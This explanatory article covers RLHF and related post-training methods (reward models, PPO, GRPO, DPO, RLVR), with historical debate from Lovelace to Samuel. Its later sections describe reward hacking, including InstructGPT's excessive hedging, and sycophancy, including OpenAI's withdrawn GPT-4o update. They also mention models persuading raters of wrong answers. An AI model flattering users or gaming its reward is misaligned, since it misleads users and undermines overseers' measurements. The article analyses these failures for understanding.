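# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether AI can learn more than it was programmed to do

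## What it means for an ability to be programmed, specified or learned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. It is best known for training language models, which are programs that generate text. People compare two or more of a model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes answers of that kind more probable. The method became famous when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still use it alongside several newer methods.

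Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. People can often tell a good summary from a bad one without being able to state the rule that separates them, so they can't write that rule into a program. A model that learns to write good summaries anyway does something its makers never spelled out. In that sense AI can clearly learn more than it was programmed to do, but researchers disagree about whether it can in other senses.

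Part of the trouble is that people use "program," "specify" and "learn" loosely. Programming an ability means writing down the steps that produce it, as in a routine for sorting a list. Specifying an ability means writing down a test that a successful result must pass, such as "win the game," while leaving the steps open. A machine learns an ability when an automatic procedure adjusts the machine until it does better on some test or body of examples. One ability can involve all three, as abilities in a language model usually do.

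### What developers write, and what they leave to training

A language model takes in text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. To generate text, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions involving billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

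Developers write the architecture, which determines how the parameters combine with the incoming text, and the training procedure, which is a rule for changing the parameters. They also choose the data, most of which is text that other people wrote for other purposes. For the later stages of training, they design a reward, a number that scores each response and comes from either a model of human preferences or an automatic check.

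They do not write the values of the parameters, which start out random. The computer takes a passage from the data, calculates the probability that the model gives to the token that in fact came next, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have raised that probability. With θ for all the parameters together and η for a small step size, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

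where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. People wrote that line. The computer applies it across trillions of tokens, and nobody chose the values of θ that come out at the end. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives two homely examples: no programmer enters the fact that apples grow on trees, or that the verb "bring" needs an object, yet trained models pick up both. Even after training the parameters look like a heap of random numbers, and developers mostly find out what a new model can do by trying it.

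A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the name of George W. Bush. It then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, the rights of plant breeders and finally the calendar for 2009. Training fitted its parameters to the way documents continue, and documents seldom stop after one correct answer.

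Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Lambert divides it into three parts: imitation of example requests and replies, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. He thinks imitation mostly teaches format and preference training mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in ability. Training on the checkable tasks then raises performance in the domains where checks exist.

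Reinforcement learning brings its own vocabulary, which researchers developed for robots and games. An agent acts in an environment, collects rewards, and follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) carries these terms over to text: the language model is the agent, and the environment is whatever evaluates the model's output. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly uses "policy" for the language model itself while training adjusts it. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the policy assigns the probability

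$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

and reinforcement learning changes θ so that responses with a high reward gain probability at the expense of the rest. Each factor in the product is greater than zero, so a base model could in principle produce any text at all by luck, including a correct proof of a hard theorem. Saying that a model "can" do something therefore has to mean that it does so with a useful probability, under some stated prompt and within some number of attempts.

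This is one reason to distinguish capability from behaviour. A model's capability is what it can do when asked in some reasonable way, and its behaviour is what it usually does. Llama's base model could name the president but usually rambled instead. In a more consequential case that CSET mentions, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model already had the capability and earlier tests had understated it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out such a capability.

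Passing a test shows that a model has a capability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. So when someone reports that post-training added a skill, another possible explanation is nearly always that the base model already had the skill and post-training made it show up reliably.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The idea that a machine can do only what people order it to do is much older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, and added long notes of her own. In *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerated ideas about the machine, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

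She thought that the engine could produce new results, but only by a method that a person had given it. In another note she pointed out that nobody need have worked out a formula before the engine solves it, so long as someone knows the series of operations. She counted this among its advantages over Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could start only from numbers that a person had already computed. She also supposed that the engine might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form that suited it.

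Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. A machine does only what its instructions, applied to its data, determine.
2. People write the instructions.
3. To write instructions that achieve a result, people must already know a way of achieving it.
4. Therefore a machine can achieve only what people already know how to achieve.

The word "only" is a later addition to Lovelace's famous sentence, but it fits the lines around it, where she denies that the engine has any power of anticipating truths. The argument was still in use in 1964, when Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that a computer's conclusions "are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". This is the argument's opening premise, and it is correct, but the argument's conclusion follows only if the people who feed in the program also know its consequences, or at least how to work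 them out.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) rejected the view that machines cannot surprise us, reporting that they took him by surprise "with great frequency". He attributed that view to the fallacy that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences, and he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to it. He also described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

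This only partly answers Lovelace, because a page of random digits is also surprising and nobody credits it with ability. Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He also noted that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine could originate something, the Engine could imitate that machine, given enough storage and speed. That argument is sound, but it leaves open whether any such machine exists.

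Turing's discussion of learning gives a stronger argument against the claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He defined these without assuming that the machine has feelings. A reward signal makes the events that led to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes the events that led to it less likely to recur. That definition still roughly describes reinforcement learning. Turing noted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he found the claim strange for that reason.

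He saw that the proposal looks paradoxical, since a machine's rules of operation are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules for changing them stay fixed. In a language model, the architecture and the update formula stay fixed while learning changes the parameters θ.

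Turing also acknowledged that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them given. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels as well. A language model has such a channel in the text it trains on before it receives any rewards. Turing had little evidence in 1950. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful.

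### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's work on checkers (draughts) with an IBM 704 computer provided stronger evidence. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote it. The way it learned shows which parts of its ability came from Samuel.

The program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a weighted sum,

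$$V(\text{board}) = c_1 f_1(\text{board}) + c_2 f_2(\text{board}) + \cdots + c_{16} f_{16}(\text{board})$$

plus a separate term for the balance of pieces. Each f measured some feature of the position, such as how freely a side could move, and each c said how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not supply the weights, because he did not know them. For some features he did not know whether they helped or hurt.

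Samuel set the weights by having two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If looking ahead gave a better result, the features that had counted in the position's favor gained weight, and if it gave a worse one, they lost weight. Samuel worried about circularity, because the only available measure of good play was the formula he wanted to improve. The method avoids this because the formula's crudeness matters less the further ahead the program looks, so the deeper calculation could correct the shallow one.

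Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it would not stay stuck. The program also moved features that stayed unhelpful to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced them with others. It replaced 29 features this way in an early series of 28 games, which began with all weights equal.

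Lovelace's premise about knowledge fails here. Samuel wrote every instruction, and the machine did only what those instructions determined, but he knew only how to search for a way of playing as well as the finished program did. The premise can be repaired to say that people must know some procedure that leads to the result, but this weakens the conclusion. A machine can then achieve only what some procedure of ours leads to, which does not limit it to our own level of skill.

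Samuel still specified a lot in his checkers program. He chose the features, because he found no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own, although he would have liked it to. He also fixed the direction of play. If he had reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at doing so. He described that sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the task.

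Modern language models need less from their makers because they form their own features. Samuel contrasted his own method with training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought was a long way from practical use. Language models descend from that other approach. People still choose the data and the objective, and a bad choice of objective can do great harm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the example of a machine that learns strategy from a war game. He warned that if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

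Wiener also used the checkers program to argue against the popular view that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. Samuel defended that view four months later in the same journal. He wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions, according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer set.

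Neither Samuel nor Wiener doubted that Samuel's program could beat him. They disagreed about what counts as putting something into a program. If Samuel put in everything that follows from his procedure, his statement is true, but no performance, however good, could count against it. If he put in only what he knew or could have written down, the statement is false of his own program's weights. Wiener therefore seems to have the better argument about skill, but Samuel's position on goals holds at least for a program whose objective he had set by hand.

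### Why "emergent" does not settle the matter

People who reject Lovelace's conclusion often say that the abilities of neural networks, the family of trainable functions that includes language models, are emergent. The word comes from the study of complex systems. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty, which means only that a whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny though a gold atom is not, and a language model can conjugate a verb though no single parameter can. CSET concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only its basic structure and its training algorithm.

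A large model that writes working software and a small one that misreads handwriting both rely on learned parameters that nobody set by hand. Since this is true of every learned ability, good or bad, it doesn't help identify the ones that go beyond human skill or beyond what the developers wanted.

The word "emergence" also invites stronger readings than the weak sense supports. McKenzie lists unpredictability and sudden change among the features that writers associate with emergence, and notes that nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient for novelty. Researchers on language models often reserve "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, which is a separate and disputed claim. Some philosophers use "strong emergence" for wholes whose behaviour cannot be predicted from their parts even in principle. CSET rules that out for neural networks, where such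 prediction is very hard but not impossible. Although people wrote the training procedure and picked the data, a television report said that AI systems were "teaching themselves" unexpected skills. CSET objects that no scientific definition of emergence ever included self-teaching.

### Five things a model might exceed

Whether an AI has learned "more than it was programmed to do" depends on the measure. Samuel's checkers program played better than he did, but its objective was still the one he gave it, so it exceeded what he put in only if the measure is skill. At least five measures are in use for language models, and a model can meet some of them without meeting the others.

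- The code its makers wrote. A model translates from French although no line of its program mentions French grammar.
- The skill of the people who rate it. A model trains on the preferences of average chess players and ends up playing better than any of them.
- The base model. After reinforcement learning, a model solves a kind of problem that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.
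- The prediction from smaller models. A large model adds long numbers correctly, although the trend across its smaller relatives pointed to failure.
- The aim of the training. Developers reward a model for helpful answers and it learns to flatter its users.

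## How human judgements and automatic checks become a reward

Whether a model has gone beyond its raters, its base model or the aim of its training depends partly on what the reward measures and how training uses it. Most later work builds on the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a family of models based on its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps: imitation of example answers, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

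### Example answers and comparisons

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. They first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some written by customers and some by the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers by predicting the next token, as in its original training. The resulting model replied to requests, so its responses were worth comparing.

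In the second step, models generated several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

People compare responses because it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Preference Data*, Lambert considers it far easier, for both people and AI models. The winning response can be wrong as long as it is better than the alternatives shown, and Lambert notes that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. The judgements are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

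### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response that the policy writes during training, which is far more text than 40 people could read. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The usual form is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a single number r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference:

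$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

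To build the reward model, they took an imitation-trained model and replaced the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all the pairs. With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so surprising choices push the parameters harder. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training of the larger reward models could be unstable.

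To test whether a reward model learns more than the habits of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors they were trained on and 70% of those made by the remaining group. The contractors agreed with one another at about the same rate, so the reward models had picked up most of what the contractors had in common.

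The Bradley-Terry form also loses information. It can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the fitted rewards are equal, just as they would be if no rater had a preference.

### The objective and its exact solution

For the last step, OpenAI used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Pushed too far, this finds text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, a failure known as over-optimisation. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

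$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy π matches the starting model π_ref and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model found improbable. Developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. In RLHF the starting model is normally the imitation-trained model, so the penalty measures distance from that model rather than from the base model.

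This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each response's old probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Suppose that only three responses are possible:

| Response | Reward | Old probability | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
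|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Third | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1, training makes the best response four times as probable, but it is still the least common of the three. Halving β makes it the most common. At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 and the KL penalty is 0.25, so the objective is 0.56. A policy that always gave the best response would get a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 3.0, so its objective would be −1.0, compared with 0.35 for the untrained policy.

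A short proof appears in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). For any policy q, the objective can be rewritten as

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. In the example, log Z is 0.56, which matches the value above.

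The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), it is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, control theorists derived versions of it in 2005 and 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. It also has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the starting model's probabilities as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence.

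Because the solution multiplies old probabilities, a response that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. In a language model no text starts at exactly zero, but a great many texts start very close to it. In theory, the reward can still make these likely. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.04, the solution makes each right answer about 70 billion times more probable relative to the wrong ones. Real training can't compute that solution, because it would have to score every possible response. It works from samples, so a response that is never sampled is never rewarded. This limit is the starting point for researchers who think that reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do.

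### Learning from samples: PPO and GRPO

Policy-gradient training approaches the solution in small steps. The policy samples a response, the response gets a score, and the computer changes the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the update rule from the original text training with two changes. The model now trains on text it generated itself, and each step is multiplied by a number A, the advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the reward the policy usually earns on that prompt. If the policy usually earns 6 and a response earns 5, the advantage is −1 and the update makes that response less probable. Nobody shows the policy a better answer, so it has to come across one in its own responses.

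For InstructGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO is designed to reuse each batch of samples for several updates. Doing this naively often changed the policy so much that it stopped working, so PPO compares the new probability of each action (for a language model, each token) with its probability when the batch was sampled. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, or a bad one 20% less, moving it further no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, training with no such limit averaged −0.39 and PPO averaged 0.82.

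PPO restricts how far the policy moves on one batch, but the policy could still move far from the starting model over thousands of batches. The KL penalty therefore reduces the reward as the policy's total distance from the starting model grows. InstructGPT's training used both.

PPO also needs an estimate of how well the policy usually does. Another network, the critic, provides this by predicting the reward from the text so far. PPO-style RLHF therefore runs four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

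Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the critic. The policy answers the same question many times, and each answer's advantage comes from a comparison with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation. Say the policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, 4 are correct, and correct answers earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success gets a much stronger push than a common one.

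If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all of them fail, as happens when it is far too easy or far too hard, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the policy then learns nothing from that problem, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. More attempts help up to a point, and the *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 per question.

GRPO is now closely associated with automatic checks, but it works with any reward. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, and DeepSeek-V3's developers reported that it brought their model closer to human preferences and raised its benchmark scores.

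### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution also suggested a way of avoiding reinforcement learning altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over all possible responses. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

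$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The three-response example shows why this works. At β = 1, the second response became 1.55 times as probable as before, and the first fell to 0.57 of its old probability. Dividing 1.55 by 0.57 gives 2.72, whose natural logarithm is 1, the difference between the two responses' rewards. So anyone who has the policy and the starting model can calculate the reward differences from their probabilities.

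Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on this loss with a fixed set of human comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

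DPO became very popular because it is simple and takes little compute. In the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) estimated that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance, but he observes in his textbook that reinforcement learning still keeps winning out. One likely reason is that DPO's comparisons are fixed in advance, so they do not change as the policy does. A test in *DeepSeekMath* is consistent with this explanation, though it used a simpler method in which the model imitates its own correct answers. Early in training, answers from the original model worked about as well as answers from the current model, but later the current model's answers worked clearly better.

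### AI raters

A language model can also act as the rater. Developers can give it two responses and a written rubric, ask which response fits the rubric better, and use its choices as comparison data. People then contribute the rubric and any judgements used to train the rater. AI rating costs much less than human labelling, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two biases in AI raters: they tend to favour their own output, and the order of the responses affects their choice.

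Lambert told his audience in March 2026 that much of the feedback in "human feedback" now comes from AI. The balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models isn't public. Some comparisons need no rater. In one of Lambert's examples, a prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can prompt a model once with that constraint and once without it, then label the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected.

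### Replacing the rater with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks each response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or by running tests on code. The reward is typically 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name in 2024 with its Tülu 3 models, and DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous in 2025.

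An automatic checker can apply the same test to millions of responses, regardless of their writing style. In his lecture, Lambert calls its reward exact, in contrast to the learned proxy used in RLHF, but the reward is exact only about what the checker tests. A response with faulty reasoning can get the full reward if its final number is correct, and so can faulty code if it passes incomplete tests. Many tasks, such as comforting someone or writing a good summary, have no automatic checker.

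The objective stays the same whether the reward comes from human judgements or automatic checks. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* gives one formula for RLHF and RLVR, in which only the source of the reward differs. It adds that PPO and GRPO only approximate this formula. Pan and colleagues likewise conclude that RLHF, its AI-rated version and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm.

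When rewards are only 0 or 1, however, the exact solution multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. The total probability of passing rises, but the passing responses keep their proportions relative to one another. At β = 0.5, a policy that passed 10% of the time would pass 45% of the time, and a clumsy correct proof that had been twice as common as an elegant one would still be twice as common. A reward model changes that ratio because it gives the two proofs different scores.

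A theorem about the shared objective therefore holds for both methods, but an experimental finding about RLVR may not apply to RLHF, because the rewards carry different errors and are usually used for different tasks. Lambert names over-optimisation as the main difficulty of RLHF, and for RLVR the question of whether gains on the training tasks carry over to others. If an experiment found that RLVR on mathematics does not widen the range of problems a model can solve, that would tell us little about whether RLHF changes how the model treats a distressed user. Findings about RLHF may likewise not apply to RLVR. Raters who enjoy flattery can teach a model to flatter, but a program that only compares final answers doesn't reward flattery.

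### How laboratories combine the two

Most developers who publish their methods use both human judgements and automatic checks. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook traces how training changed across several published recipes. Tülu 3 was first trained to imitate about a million examples, then trained on about a million preference pairs, and then put through a small RLVR stage with about 10,000 prompts.

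DeepSeek used RLVR much more heavily to train R1. It first trained the model to imitate more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran RLVR on reasoning problems until performance levelled off. It used that model to help build a new set of about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and trained on these by imitation. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with rewards from preference models. Reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used for the underlying model's original text training. Lambert expects that share to keep growing as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

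In several training recipes from 2026, developers train specialist versions of a model for different domains, each with its own imitation data and extensive reinforcement learning. They then train a single final model to match the specialists on text that the final model writes. Xiaomi first documented this approach in its report on MiMo-V2-Flash. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combined nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each combined more than ten. The laboratories have not settled on one recipe. GLM-5 uses the same kind of merging, but only after three stages of reinforcement learning.

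According to Lambert, the overall trend is to use more computing power at every stage and to shift more of it to RLVR. Developers still use human preferences, but methods based on them now change much more slowly. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full training methods, so this account is based mostly on models whose makers release more detail. A finished model has usually gone through imitation, preference training and RLVR, so comparing it with its base model can't show which of them caused a given change.

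## What training on human feedback changes in a model's behaviour

OpenAI built InstructGPT because GPT-3, its base model, often failed to do what users asked. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI to rank the model's answers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI picked people who were good at recognising offensive or otherwise sensitive text and whose rankings tended to match those of its own researchers. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI staff and ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, about four fifths of which came from customers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the training as fitting the model to the stated preferences of a specific group rather than to "human values" in general.

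This modest amount of data had a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Some of the raters had supplied the training data, but a second group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The small model's advantage was that it answered the request, although it almost certainly knew less than the large one.

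The training also changed how the model responded to kinds of requests that the contractors had rarely rated. About 96% of the data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT started telling the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice answers, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right. OpenAI picked these prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often the training carries over in this way. InstructGPT also often replied in English to requests in other languages. GPT-3 could already write French and had some grasp of code (it answered the question about the list roughly half the time), so the tendency to treat a prompt as a request is what carried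 over.

Training on human feedback at first made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning. A larger KL penalty did not have the same effect.

InstructGPT also picked up unwanted habits, such as hedging too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the contractors therefore tended to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned to do the same.

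This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The model does not need a plan to do this, because training makes any kind of response that scores well more probable. A model that hedges about pumpkins has learned something its designers did not mean to teach it, though not a valuable skill.

### How comparisons come to reward agreement

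Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, can arise in a similar way. A comparison records which answer a rater chose but not the reason. If a user states a mistaken belief, the model can either correct it or agree. Raters who notice the mistake choose the correction. Raters who miss it think both answers look equally well informed but find the agreeable one more pleasant to read, so suppose they choose it 75% of the time.

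For mistakes of this second kind, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If the starting model agreed half the time, the exact solution from the previous section, with β = 0.5, makes it agree 90% of the time. The trained model corrects the mistakes that raters would catch and confirms most of the others. To the raters this looks like pure improvement. (A model that learns to persuade raters of wrong answers is a more worrying version of the same problem.)

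In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It responded to the problem on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

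The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The feedback buttons therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

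OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a related reason. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a test of whether users like a model can't reveal that it flatters them too much. Automatic tests also gave good results, but none of those that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

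### When the measured reward rises and quality falls

OpenAI's account gives no measurements of how quality changed during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in an artificial setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge a model at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy with both reward models.

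They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other, called best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. Under both methods the proxy's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in true quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

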